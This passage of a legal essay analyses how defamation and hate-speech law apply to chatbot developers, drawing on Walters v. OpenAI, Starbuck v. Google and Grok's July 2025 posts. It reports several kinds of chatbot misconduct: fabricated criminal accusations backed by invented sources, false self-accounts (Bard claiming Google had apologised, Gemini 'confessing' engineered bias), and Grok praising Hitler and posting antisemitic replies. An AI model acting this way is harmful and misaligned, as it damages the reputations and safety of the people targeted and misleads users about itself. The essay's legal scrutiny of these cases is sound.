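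OpenAI cited cases in which cautious wording had defeated a defamation claim. Walters replied that those cases involved opinions, predictions or advice, such as an investor's statement that an audit "should prove" fraud. ChatGPT's sentences about Walters had no such hedge. His distinction seems right, since a hedge inside a sentence changes what the sentence asserts, and a notice elsewhere on the page usually doesn't.

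According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also suggested that outputs can never really be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". But the reader doesn't see the probabilities. Riehl saw what looked like a legal complaint, with numbered allegations and a case number.

How developers market their chatbots also matters. Volokh accepts that a label such as "fiction" or "parody" could protect a developer, because readers would not expect facts. He notes that neither OpenAI nor Google used such a label, which would be bad for business, and that both promoted their chatbots as generally reliable. Browning adds that AI companies like to advertise results such as high scores on the bar exam. A developer can honestly sell a useful product while admitting that it makes mistakes, as publishers of reference books do, but it is a problem if the developer invites people to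 rely on the answers and then argues in court that no reasonable person would.

Warnings may also offer less legal protection as chatbots improve. Inforrm, a British blog on media law, suggests that the Georgia court's view of the reasonable user will be harder to defend as more people trust AI in their daily work. If chatbots make fewer errors, they will harm fewer people, but readers will have more reason to believe the errors that remain.

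The third premise is partly correct. A statement that no reasonable reader takes as fact doesn't damage anyone's reputation, even if the person it describes never saw the warning. But Keller never agreed to anything. Volokh points out that users may waive their own claims by accepting a developer's terms, but cannot waive the rights of the people they ask about. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, he answers readers who would rather blame gullible users. If patients leave a doctor because a gossip magazine falsely reported that he had been convicted of a crime, he can sue the magazine but not the patients who believed it, and the magazine can't defend itself by arguing that its readers should have known better.

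The Munich court's approach, which made Google answer for the AI Overview as its own statement, leaves little room for a general warning.

A better argument for developers is that a chatbot's answer can be valuable as a first attempt at research, provided the user checks it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh calls this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. The law already protects some provisional statements. Many places protect people who report suspected child abuse in good faith, because officials will investigate before they act, according to a review of Volokh's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Volokh considered a similar privilege for AI but rejected it because users often treat a chatbot's answer less cautiously than officials treat an unconfirmed report. The privilege would suit a journalist like Riehl, who checked the answer,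 much better than a landlord who looks up a tenant and may not check.

General warnings can still save developers money. According to the Jotwell review, too, they don't rule out liability, but they will probably make judges and some juries doubt that the output caused the harm. A more specific message can give users a stronger reason to doubt an output. ChatGPT's reply that it couldn't open the link gave Riehl a reason to distrust any summary of the linked document, which the general warning below the text box did not.

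Hedging the accusation itself is less reliable. Volokh thinks a writer could still commit libel by saying that he may be misremembering but recalls that Mary Johnson was convicted of embezzlement. A chatbot that replied "I may be wrong, but Keller was convicted of fraud" would have the same problem. A safer reply would be that it had found no reliable information about a conviction.

### Who has to see the output

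If Keller asks a chatbot about herself and nobody else sees the answer, there is no publication. She might suspect that other users got the same answer, but one reply is weak evidence of that, as Riehl and Walters found when they tried to reproduce theirs. To prove it, she would need a witness or the developer's logs.

A journalist who asks about Keller to test whether the chatbot will defame her is still a third party. A small audience does not by itself rule out a claim. Walters relied on *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court upheld damages over a false credit report sent to only five subscribers. The journalist's scepticism is a bigger problem for Keller, because someone who expects a false answer is unlikely to believe it or think less of her. If Keller arranged the test, the developer could also argue that she had invited the statement.

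OpenAI accused Riehl of deliberately misusing ChatGPT. His persistence probably contributed to the error, but he had asked for a summary of a real document and had not mentioned Walters or embezzlement, which is quite different from asking for a story in which Walters embezzles money.

Suppose a thousand users ask about Keller and each gets a differently worded answer. Some are told that she was convicted, others that she faced an investigation, and a few that she had "legal difficulties". Each answer is a separate communication, and their meanings differ. Keller would have a much easier case against a newspaper article that reached a thousand people, because she could bring a copy to court and point to the circulation figures, whereas the developer holds the records of what the chatbot told its users.

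According to the Jotwell review, someone who can prove that an employer rejected them after reading a false AI answer seems to have a strong claim. Someone who hears from a friend that a chatbot makes false accusations about them, but can't find out who else has seen the accusations, will struggle to prove causation or recover much money, even though they may have suffered more.

### Serious harm in England and Australia

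In England, section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 excludes minor cases. A statement is defamatory only if its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A business must show serious financial loss. Inforrm applies this test to the facts of *Walters* and concludes that Walters would probably have struggled in England too, because the only reader didn't believe the accusation.

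The English test seems to suit chatbots better than the Georgia court's first ground. An English judge could accept that ChatGPT had accused Walters of embezzlement and still dismiss his claim because the accusation did him no serious harm. The judge would not have to hold that a reasonable person cannot take a chatbot's answer as fact, a holding that would also count against people who suffered real losses. One reader could be enough to meet the test if that reader was Keller's prospective employer. The thousand differently worded answers would be more difficult, since the Act refers to the harm caused by publishing "a statement", and each answer might do only a little harm.

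Most Australian states have applied a very similar test since 2021. Before suing, a claimant there must also send the publisher a "concerns notice" that describes the accusation and the serious harm it has done, and must give the publisher time to offer a correction or other amends. The rules for companies are stricter than in England. A business with ten or more employees generally cannot sue for defamation, so a firm like Wolf River Electric might have no claim in Australia even if it could prove that it had lost contracts.

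Australia came close to having the first chatbot defamation case. In March 2023, lawyers for Brian Hood, the mayor of a district near Melbourne, sent OpenAI a concerns notice because ChatGPT had stated that Hood went to prison for bribery. Hood had in fact alerted the authorities to bribes paid by agents of a banknote-printing company. Browning recounts that Hood eventually decided not to sue. A newer version of ChatGPT described his role correctly, and he had already drawn public attention to the error. He also cited the cost of fighting a large company and the difficulty of proving how many people had seen the false answer.

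No court in England or Australia appears to have decided a defamation claim over a chatbot's output. Inforrm wrote in July 2026 that even the question of who publishes an AI-generated statement was open in England.

American law may also begin to require more evidence of harm. A preliminary draft of the new Restatement, cited in the Jotwell review, would end presumed damages for claimants who offer no specific evidence that their reputation suffered, leaving them with only nominal damages. Keller could then prove that the chatbot gave a thousand people a false answer about her and still recover almost nothing, unless she could find one who had acted on it.

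## Fault: what the developer knew or should have done

Even if Keller finds an employer who read about the false conviction and hired someone else, in the United States she usually still has to prove that the developer was at fault. If a newspaper had published the claim, she could point to a reporter who never called her or an editor who ignored her denial. But nobody at the developer wrote the sentence about her or read it before it reached the employer, and probably nobody there had heard of her.

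### Three standards written for people

Strict liability means paying for harm even if one was careful. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would. Actual malice, which Walters could not prove, means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is. Despite its name, it does not require ill will. The US Supreme Court introduced the standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and the Media Law Resource Center (2023) explains that the claimant must prove it by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than most civil cases require.

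The standard of fault depends on the claimant and the subject of the statement. Eugene Volokh sets out the rules in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a Volokh Conspiracy post from the draft of his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?* Public figures must prove actual malice. Private people must prove at least negligence if the statement concerns a matter of public interest. On purely private matters the Constitution may allow strict liability, but almost every state requires negligence there too. Keller therefore has to prove negligence, while an activist like Robby Starbuck has to prove actual malice.

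Strict liability would be the simplest to apply, because the court would not have to decide what the developer knew or should have done. Product law already works this way for some defects, such as a car's sticking accelerator, and the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* notes that claimants have tried the same theory on chatbots that gave bad legal or medical information. A newspaper under strict liability can drop a risky story, but a developer never sees the sentence about Keller in advance, so it could only be sure of avoiding liability by having its chatbot say nothing about anyone.

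Negligence depends on conduct, and it is hard to say which of a developer's conduct matters when a chatbot makes a false statement. A reporter can be careful or careless with a single story, but a developer's choices about training and filters affect all of its chatbot's answers, and none of those choices is about Keller. Even a well-designed system will sometimes generate a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime.

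Actual malice is harder still, since it depends on a state of mind. Quinn Emanuel find it implausible that a language model "knew" whether its next word was true. Grimmelmann's *AI and Defamation* cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that AI systems lack the intentions that some kinds of liability require. That is probably right, but the defendant is the company, and American law requires the claimant to "bring home" the state of mind to the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication. These people are easy to identify at a newspaper, but at a developer they could be the engineers who trained the model, the team that maintains the output filter, or whoever reads the complaints.

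A claimant can look for fault in the design of the model, in the company's handling of a specific complaint, or in the intentions of its staff. Keller would need an expert witness to prove bad design, little more than a dated letter to prove that the company ignored her complaint, and the company's internal documents to prove bad intentions.

### What counts as a careful design

Volokh treats the chatbot as a product whose design may be defective. Keller would have to name a precaution that the developer could have taken, and show that it would have prevented the sentence without spoiling the product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes several possible precautions. Software could check that every quotation in an answer exists in the training data. If that proved impractical, the chatbot could stop using quotation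 marks outside fiction, because readers take them to mean that somebody really said the words.

The software could also recheck any answer that accuses a person of misconduct. Volokh once asked GPT-4 for real examples of law professors with criminal convictions. It named a professor and mentioned allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, it said there had been none. If the software had asked the follow-up question itself, no user would have seen the accusation. This is only one exchange, though, and chatbots also back down from true statements when users question them. A recheck would be of little use if it removed true accusations as often as false ones.

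Whether leaving out a precaution is negligent depends largely on what the precaution costs. Let *c* be the cost of rechecking one answer, *p* the chance that the answer contains an invented accusation, *r* the share of invented accusations that the recheck catches, and *L* the average harm that each one does. The recheck is worth its cost if *c* < *r* × *p* × *L*. Suppose that one in 1,000 answers about someone's misconduct contains an invented accusation, that the average harm is $100, and that the recheck catches half. It then prevents five cents of harm per answer, so a developer that could run it for one cent ought to. Rechecking every answer on every subject would be much harder to justify, because if only one answer in 1,000 mentions misconduct, the benefit falls to 0.005 cents per answer. These figures are hypothetical, and a court would also have to count the true and useful answers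 that the recheck suppressed, but the example shows why Volokh limits the idea to accusations.

Precautions that were speculative in 2023 are now easier to demand. A chatbot that answers from retrieved web pages already has the text to check its claims against, as the Munich court pointed out about AI Overviews.

Volokh also asks whether the company considered the risk of defamation at all. In March 2023 OpenAI published a 100-page report on GPT-4 that discussed hate speech, self-harm and help with planning attacks, but he found no mention of libel, defamation or reputation in it. No large developer could credibly claim to be unaware of the risk today.

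In practice, Keller would struggle to get evidence of fault. Mark Walters lost on negligence because he offered none. Volokh accepts that lay judges and juries would have to evaluate complicated technical claims about feasible designs, as they already do with cars and medicines. The developer holds the relevant documents, but Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may soon order companies to produce records of training data, moderation filters and complaint handling. Keller would still have to pay someone to interpret those records.

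### What a complaint changes

A complaint gives the developer knowledge it lacked when it designed the system. Suppose Keller writes to the developer, quotes the sentence and encloses a certificate showing that she has no criminal record. Somebody there now knows that the chatbot is producing a specific false accusation against her.

Volokh suggests that the company could, without retraining the model, keep a table of assertions it knows to be false and use software to check each answer against the table before the user sees it. Because the model's wording varies, the software would have to recognise the meaning, not just the name and a phrase. It would sometimes block harmless mentions of Keller and sometimes miss the accusation. Volokh would require only reasonable steps, and he argues that a company that takes none acts with knowledge or recklessness. He relies on *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*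 (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that could have cleared the claimant.

Volokh makes an exception for real disputes. If a credible newspaper had reported that Keller was convicted and she said the newspaper was wrong, he doubts that the developer should have to investigate. This seems sensible, but it means a complaint helps most against claims the chatbot made up, which are also the easiest to check.

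Courts usually judge fault at the moment of publication. Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, found that American courts had not settled whether an author who posts an article in good faith and later learns that it is false must remove or correct it. This uncertainty mostly doesn't affect chatbots, because each answer is a new statement. A developer that has ignored Keller's letter already has it when it publishes the next false answer. The developer is arguably in a weaker legal position than a newspaper with an old article in its archive.

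Lawyers for both claimants and developers stress whether the developer ignored notice of errors. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's note for claimants, regards a single hallucination as a hard case and recommends building a record of repeated errors, prior notice and failure to correct. Quinn Emanuel warn developers that "ignoring notice is a bad fact" and so advise them to adopt a complaints procedure.

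Scholars disagree about how far liability should go beyond ignored complaints. Bookshops are liable for a libellous book once they know, or have reason to know, what it contains. Volokh thinks a developer should owe at least this much because, unlike a bookshop, it builds the system that writes the falsehood. Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, favour a more lenient rule, arguing that some hallucinations are inevitable and that defamation law needs "breathing space" for them. Under their proposal, a developer that warned its users and kept search records for a limited time would count as a distributor, like the bookshop. The records would help Keller, who otherwise can't find out who saw the accusation. But she would probably lose her claim over the design of the model, and she would usually get no compensation for harm done before her first complaint.

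Torts scholar John Goldberg, reviewing Volokh's article for Jotwell, finds most of its legal analysis persuasive. But while Volokh worries that liability could become crushing or make chatbots less useful, Goldberg thinks there may be too little liability, because victims will struggle to prove causation and loss, and because Congress may step in to protect the industry, as it did with Section 230 after little more than a hint of liability in 1995. The small number of lawsuits so far supports Goldberg's view, with only nine such cases in US courts by the summer of 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's running coverage.

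### The complaints and outputs in Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck alleges both that Google ignored his complaints and that it meant to harm him. According to his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), in December 2023 Bard, the chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles, videos and books that did not exist. It also produced arguments for executing him. Starbuck posted about it on X the day he found out, tagging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. An employee who had tested Bard asked him for details. He posted again in February 2024, and a senior director for Bard began following his account. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned.

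Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs that begin on 14 August 2025, not over what Bard wrote in 2023. His lawyers had already sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and he says that Google's legal support team confirmed receiving them.

Fifteen of the 22 outputs date from the eight days up to 21 August. The complaint attributes most of these to a Google chatbot called Gemma. According to Gemma, several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, and he posed an unacceptable risk to children. Four of the 22 outputs placed him at or near the Capitol riot of January 2021, when he says he was in Tennessee. Gemini later claimed he had also been convicted of assault. The chatbots cited invented articles to support these claims, including one attributed to a named reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*.

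### Google's defences

Google moved to dismiss the suit in November 2025. For that motion, it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. It argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the outputs and had not alleged facts that would show actual malice. It also argued that he had not alleged real damage, which he had to do because the law of Tennessee, where he lives, does not presume harm to reputation. Google did not raise Section 230 in the motion.

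Google also argued that if Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the outputs, he has no defamation claim, according to Mind Matters (2025). PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports a Google spokesman's statement that a creative user can prompt a chatbot into saying misleading things. Google has a point about answers that Starbuck asked for and only he saw, and his complaint quotes few of the prompts. But the argument doesn't cover answers given to other people. Starbuck says that a woman asked him about assault allegations after a member of her mothers' group looked him up with Google's AI, and that Google's AI also led a stranger to believe he had joined the riot.

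### The ruling of 24 July 2026

Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court rejected all of Google's objections. Delaware's lenient test required her to accept Starbuck's factual allegations as true. Volokh and Bambauer (2026) discuss the state's "unusually permissive pleading rules" in a podcast on the ruling. Federal courts are stricter and require a claim to be plausible, so similar claims may have less chance in other courts.

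On the question of publication, Adams relied on the two people who had approached Starbuck and on the chatbot's claim that it had misinformed 2.8 million users. Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand the accusation as defamatory, whereas the Georgia court in Walters's case required that a reader believed it. Google asked her to consider its warnings, but she could not tell from the complaint what they said or who had seen them, and she left the issue for later.

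Adams noted that claimants can use circumstantial evidence to show actual malice, such as an invented story, a motive, or a refusal to retract. Starbuck had alleged fabricated sources, public posts to Google's executives and two legal letters. Neither side had shown Adams the letters. She held that they might have listed the same 22 accusations and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people might have chosen to do nothing. At trial, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice, which is a state of mind, by clear and convincing evidence.

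Much of the case may depend on what the letters said. Both predate every output in the suit, so they could have covered the accusations in those outputs only if Google's chatbots had already made them. If the letters mentioned the accusation about the Capitol riot, Starbuck has a good argument about the four later outputs that repeated it. They are less likely to have mentioned the story about a shooting in a car park, because the complaint dates that story to October.

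The letters may also have given Google a more general warning that its AI kept inventing crimes about Starbuck. A court would then have to decide whether that warning makes the company reckless about every new accusation against him. Volokh's table of known falsehoods would not have stopped the shooting story. A temporary block on all accusations against Starbuck would have stopped it, but would also have hidden any true ones.

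Google's last objection failed because emotional distress counts as damage in Tennessee, and Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family. Adams therefore didn't have to choose between the two states' laws.

The judge decided only that the case may proceed to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. She did not find that Google had defamed anyone. Discovery may hurt Starbuck too. His lawyer conceded in court that identifying the two people who approached Starbuck would probably be a problem. As of mid-November 2026, the Volokh Conspiracy's coverage listed no later step in the case.

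### Whether a chatbot's account of its own bias is evidence

One part of the case concerns whether Google intended to defame Starbuck. According to the complaint, Gemini wrote on 9 September 2025 that its falsehoods about him came from a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagreed politically, and later added that Google wanted to silence a critic. Google replied that manipulative prompts had probably produced this text. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before discovery. She thought it possible that the AI could examine its own programming, knew of a design to defame Starbuck, and had reported it accurately. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) repeats her word, calling this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice.

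The text is very weak evidence about Google. A language model doesn't normally have access to its developer's meetings or to the reasons for its own training. If a user asks why it keeps lying about him, it is likely to produce a confession of bias, whether or not the confession is true. Starbuck's own complaint shows how unreliable such accounts are. Bard told him in 2023 that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised, but he says Google did neither. In a single reply, Gemma withdrew its claims of sexual abuse as inventions and attributed new accusations to the same fictional women.

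A chatbot's account of itself could be informative only when it repeats its developer's standing instructions, which models can sometimes do. If Google had told Gemini to disparage conservative activists, the output might reveal that. But the instruction would also be in Google's records, and Starbuck could obtain it in discovery without relying on the chatbot.

Actual malice depends on what the responsible people knew, and a publisher can be responsible for spreading a sentence without believing it. Starbuck might also argue that if the outputs are Google's own statements for the purposes of defamation, the confession is too, but that wouldn't show what those people knew.

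Comparisons between people would be better evidence of bias. Bard produced an argument for Starbuck's execution, but he says it would not produce one for executing Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman. One pair of prompts proves little, because chatbots give different answers to the same question on different days. An expert could submit the same questions hundreds of times, changing only the name, using conservatives and progressives who are about equally well known. A consistent gap would show that the system treats the two groups differently, but not that anyone at Google wanted this, since the gap could come from the training text. Proving intent would require emails, instructions to human raters and records of the filters.

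### Wolf River Electric and Jeffery Battle

Wolf River Electric's case (*LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC*) may be a better test of whether a product's design was negligent. The company sued in March 2025 over the AI Overview that wrongly said Minnesota's attorney general was suing it. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) describes Wolf River as a solar business with 200 employees whose customers ended their contracts after seeing the claim. The company should only have to prove negligence unless the court finds that it is a public figure.

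The company can also point to a fairly specific precaution that Google could have taken, which was to check the AI Overview's sentence against the sources it cited. The company says those sources did not support the accusation. It has also lost customers, whereas Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm. The weakness in its case is that it claims far more than the value of the contracts it says it lost, and it will have to show that the AI Overview caused the rest of the damage. Quinn Emanuel note that even private claimants may have to prove actual malice before a court will presume damages on a matter of public concern, which a lawsuit by an attorney general almost certainly is.

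The parties have so far argued mainly about which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but a judge found that Google had missed a deadline and sent the case back to state court in January 2026. No court appears to have ruled on fault yet.

Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator, sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023 after Bing confused him with a terrorist. A federal court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, and the lawsuit has been on hold since. The docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished when Lambert checked it a year later. Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never learn whether Microsoft was negligent.

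### One false sentence under four laws

To compare the standards, suppose a chatbot tells an employer, "A court convicted Anna Keller of fraud in 2019." The model invented the conviction, but the employer believes it and rejects her job application. Keller then sends the developer proof that she has no record and asks for a correction. The developer ignores her, and a month later the chatbot repeats the sentence to a second employer, who also rejects her. Each row of the table assumes that Keller lives and sues in the place it covers.

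In Germany, fault matters for damages but not for injunctions. English law has traditionally held publishers liable for libel without proof of fault, and the defendant still has to prove that the statement is true. The Defamation Act 1996 protects a company that is not the author, editor or publisher if it took reasonable care and had no reason to believe it was helping to spread a libel. No English court has decided whether a chatbot's developer could qualify for this protection.

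| Law | First employer, before the complaint | Second employer, after the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Keller must prove negligence, probably with an expert who can name a better design. The developer will rely on its warnings. | The ignored letter is evidence of negligence. Because she asked for a correction, she may also seek punitive damages. The developer can still rely on its warnings. |
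| Delaware | She probably has to prove negligence here too, but not that the employer believed the sentence. Fairly vague allegations are enough to reach discovery. | The letter could support even a finding of actual malice, if it reached the responsible staff. |
| Germany | She can probably get an injunction if the court follows the Munich ruling, which left open whether she must complain first. Damages are doubtful without proof of fault. | An injunction is very likely. Damages become realistic, because the developer could have checked and did not. |
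| England | If the developer is the publisher, it is liable without fault once she shows serious harm. If it only distributes the text, the 1996 Act probably protects it. | The developer is probably liable in either role, provided that she shows serious harm. |

If Keller were a well-known politician, the American rows would change most. She would have to prove actual malice, so she would almost certainly lose her case over the first employer, and her case over the second would rest mainly on the ignored letter. Neither Germany nor England has an equivalent rule. England has a defence for publications on matters of public interest, but the defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing the particular statement was in the public interest. A developer would find that hard to show if none of its staff had ever read the statement.

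## Hate speech: which outputs are illegal, and who commits the offence

In the United States, Anna Keller can win a defamation case by showing that the developer was careless. To punish hate speech, a prosecutor usually has to prove more than carelessness. In much of Europe, the output that called a religious minority vermin to be driven out fits the description of a criminal offence, but no person wrote it, and the offence requires someone to have acted intentionally.

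### Incitement and Holocaust denial in Germany

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code contains several offences, quoted here from the official translation in Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code*. Subsection 1 applies to anyone who incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or calls for violent or arbitrary measures against it, "in a manner suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace". It also applies to anyone who violates the group's human dignity by insulting or maliciously maligning it. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. The vermin output probably meets both descriptions, since it degrades the group and calls for its expulsion.

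Subsection 2 punishes people who spread such content or make it available to the public, with up to three years in prison or a fine. It also punishes supplying the content to anyone under 18, and producing it in order to spread it.

Subsection 3, on the Holocaust, makes it an offence to approve of, deny or downplay the Nazi genocide publicly or in a meeting, again in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Under subsection 4, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule is punishable by up to three years if it disturbs the public peace and violates the dignity of the victims.

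*Memory Laws in Germany* (Rhein-Fischer and Mensing, 2022) describes how courts apply these conditions. Since 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court has treated denial as a threat to public peace in itself, so prosecutors don't have to prove the threat separately. They do have to prove it for downplaying, which includes giving a victim count far below the one historians have established. A court can convict someone for an ambiguous statement only if it can reasonably exclude every lawful interpretation. The constitution gives denial little protection, because the Constitutional Court held in 1994 that freedom of expression does not cover factual claims that are demonstrably untrue.

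Some cases are hard even for judges. During the Covid pandemic, opponents of vaccination wore yellow stars with the word "unvaccinated". An appeal court in Saarbrücken upheld an acquittal for this, while Bavaria's appeal court upheld a conviction in a comparable case. A developer could probably block flat Holocaust denial fairly reliably, but it can't build a filter for a rule that two appeal courts disagree on.

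Trips-Hebert's *Öffentliches Billigen von Völkerrechtsverbrechen und anderen Straftaten* describes a further offence that took effect in December 2022. It covers condoning, denying or grossly trivialising other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes in a way likely to incite hatred or violence and to disturb the public peace. A chatbot's text that denied the 1994 genocide in Rwanda and blamed the victims could now be illegal in Germany.

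### The EU minimum and France's stricter rule

Germany added that offence partly because the European Commission had opened proceedings against it for not fully implementing the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008). A framework decision sets out the criminal laws that member states must pass, but does not itself bind individuals or companies. This one requires every state to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. States must also punish the denial or gross trivialisation of genocide, but only where it is likely to incite such violence or hatred. The maximum sentence must be at least between one and three years in prison.

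French law goes further on denial. Article 24 bis, added to the 1881 press law in 1990, punishes anyone who publicly contests the existence of crimes against humanity as defined in the Nuremberg tribunal's charter. The crimes must have been committed by an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal or by someone a court has convicted. The 2014 version, reproduced in the file for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2015* (2015), sets a penalty of a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Parliament has since extended the article to certain other crimes against humanity.

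Article 24 bis does not require the denial to disturb the peace or incite anyone. A calm, footnoted public reply arguing that Auschwitz had no gas chambers would be enough. In a 2023 appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, the appellants argued that denial is punishable even if the speaker disguises it, phrases it as doubt or only insinuates it. French courts have taken this view since the 1990s. This is a problem for chatbots because they often answer contested questions by presenting two sides, and a reply that "some researchers question the official account" could count as denial.

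Because the vermin output doesn't deny anything, the natural charge in France would be provocation to hatred or violence, a separate offence in the same press law.

### The American exception for imminent lawless action

The United States has no comparable offences, and a statute that created them would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the leading case, the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for speeches he gave at a filmed rally. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

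The vermin output does not meet this test because it does not call for action at any particular time, and someone who reads it at home is unlikely to attack a neighbour within minutes. If a user wrote that he was standing with an armed crowd outside a mosque, and the chatbot replied that they should go in now, the danger would be imminent. A prosecutor would still have to show that somebody had directed the words towards causing violence. Holocaust denial is lawful in the United States, however public or insulting, but genuine threats against particular people are not.

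### Private replies and public posts

Most European hate-speech offences concern public speech, but most chatbot replies go to one person. Rhein-Fischer and Mensing cite a 2011 decision in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a mere exchange of writings between two people, unnoticed by anyone else, cannot justify a conviction for Holocaust denial. Someone who argues with a chatbot about Auschwitz in a private window is in a similar position. French law also treats private denial more leniently than public denial, though a proposed amendment in the Assemblée nationale would have made it a more serious class of offence.

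Privacy protects a developer less in Germany than this suggests. If a 16-year-old receives the vermin output in a private chat, somebody has supplied hateful content to a person under 18, and subsection 2 does not require an audience for that. A user who has a chatbot write a hateful leaflet to hand out at a football ground has produced illegal content even if he never prints it.

It is less clear whether a chatbot that will deny the Holocaust to anyone who asks makes that content "available to the public". A prosecutor could compare it to a vending machine, which serves one customer at a time but is open to everyone. The developer could reply that a vending machine is stocked with known goods, whereas the denial does not exist until a user asks for it, and the next user may get a correct answer. I expect the developer's argument to succeed if the denial is rare and to fail if almost every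 user gets the same text.

### Intent when nobody wrote the words

Under section 15 of the German code, only intentional conduct is criminal unless a provision expressly covers negligence, and section 130 does not. The Framework Decision likewise calls for states to punish "intentional conduct". Intention is rarely in doubt with a human speaker, because someone who shouts that his neighbours are vermin knows what he is shouting. The engineers who trained a chatbot did not know that it would write that sentence, and under section 16, people who are unaware of a fact that forms part of the offence lack intention.

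German courts also accept conditional intent, which means that a person recognises a result as possible and accepts it, even without wanting it. An engineer who knows that her model denies the Holocaust in one answer in ten million, and has tried hard to stop it, hardly accepts the denial. An engineer at another company who sees denials in every round of testing, and releases the model anyway because controversy attracts users, is much closer to conditional intent, although a prosecutor would need the test results and his messages to prove it.

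A prosecutor therefore has to look for a human decision made before or after the output, such as training the model, writing its instructions, typing the request, or leaving the reply online after learning what it contained.

Charging people as accessories does not solve the problem. The Framework Decision requires states to punish aiding and abetting, but under German law an accessory must help another person to commit an intentional offence. If a pupil asks an innocent question about Auschwitz and the chatbot replies with a denial, the developer has not helped anyone to commit an offence, because the pupil has committed none and the chatbot is not a person.

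### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok replies to users on X publicly from its own account. On 8 July 2025, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with an account that had apparently celebrated the deaths of children in Texas floods. Grok named Adolf Hitler and added that he would act decisively. In addition to the "MechaHitler" replies, Grok posted others that associated Jewish surnames with hatred of white people.

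xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text, and announced that it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it. It also removed a line from Grok's published instructions that told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a code update that was active for 16 hours and brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, the instructions made Grok echo extremist posts when it should have declined to answer. The company removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions. In the same week, a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked over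 insults to the country's president.

Under German law, the posts about Jewish surnames could well be incitement to hatred, and the praise of Hitler could be glorification of Nazi rule. The posts were public, so the uncertainty about private chats doesn't apply. The posts were lawful in the United States.

If xAI's explanation is accurate, it points towards negligence, because someone who restores old code by mistake does not intend the result. The instruction about politically incorrect claims is more awkward for the company because somebody wrote it on purpose. That instruction alone would probably not prove intent, since a person can want a chatbot to be blunt about immigration or gender without accepting that it will praise Hitler. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over the July posts, but the posts make it harder for xAI's staff to claim, about any later output, that they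 did not know Grok could produce such things.

### The user

A user who asks for hate speech and then publishes it is the easiest person to convict. He knows what the text contains, and a court can treat the chatbot as his tool, much like a printer. xAI has taken a similar position on images. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported that the company was suing a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to generate illegal pictures. Developers have an interest in blaming the user, but they are often right to do so when the misuse is deliberate.

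The case against the user is weak if he asked a neutral question. On X, someone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and the reply appears in public before he has read it. If Grok answers with a denial, he neither wrote nor intended it. The case is stronger against a user who has spent an hour coaxing Grok to praise Hitler, because he has probably accepted that it will eventually do so in public.

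### The developer as a company

The argument for holding the company responsible is that it trained the model, earns money from it, and is the only party that can change it. Article 5 of the Framework Decision seems to support this argument. It requires that a company be liable for hate speech that someone in a leading position commits for its benefit. The company must also be liable if poor supervision by such a person allowed someone "under its authority" to commit the offence. The penalties must include fines and may include exclusion from public aid or the winding-up of the company.

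The rule on poor supervision applies only if a person under the company's authority commits an offence. A court could treat the chatbot like an employee for this purpose, but criminal courts are usually reluctant to stretch a statute in this way, and section 1 of the German criminal code allows punishment only if the act was already a crime when it was committed. German courts also cannot convict companies of crimes, although authorities can fine them for offences by their managers. A prosecutor investigating a company therefore still has to look for a human offender inside it.

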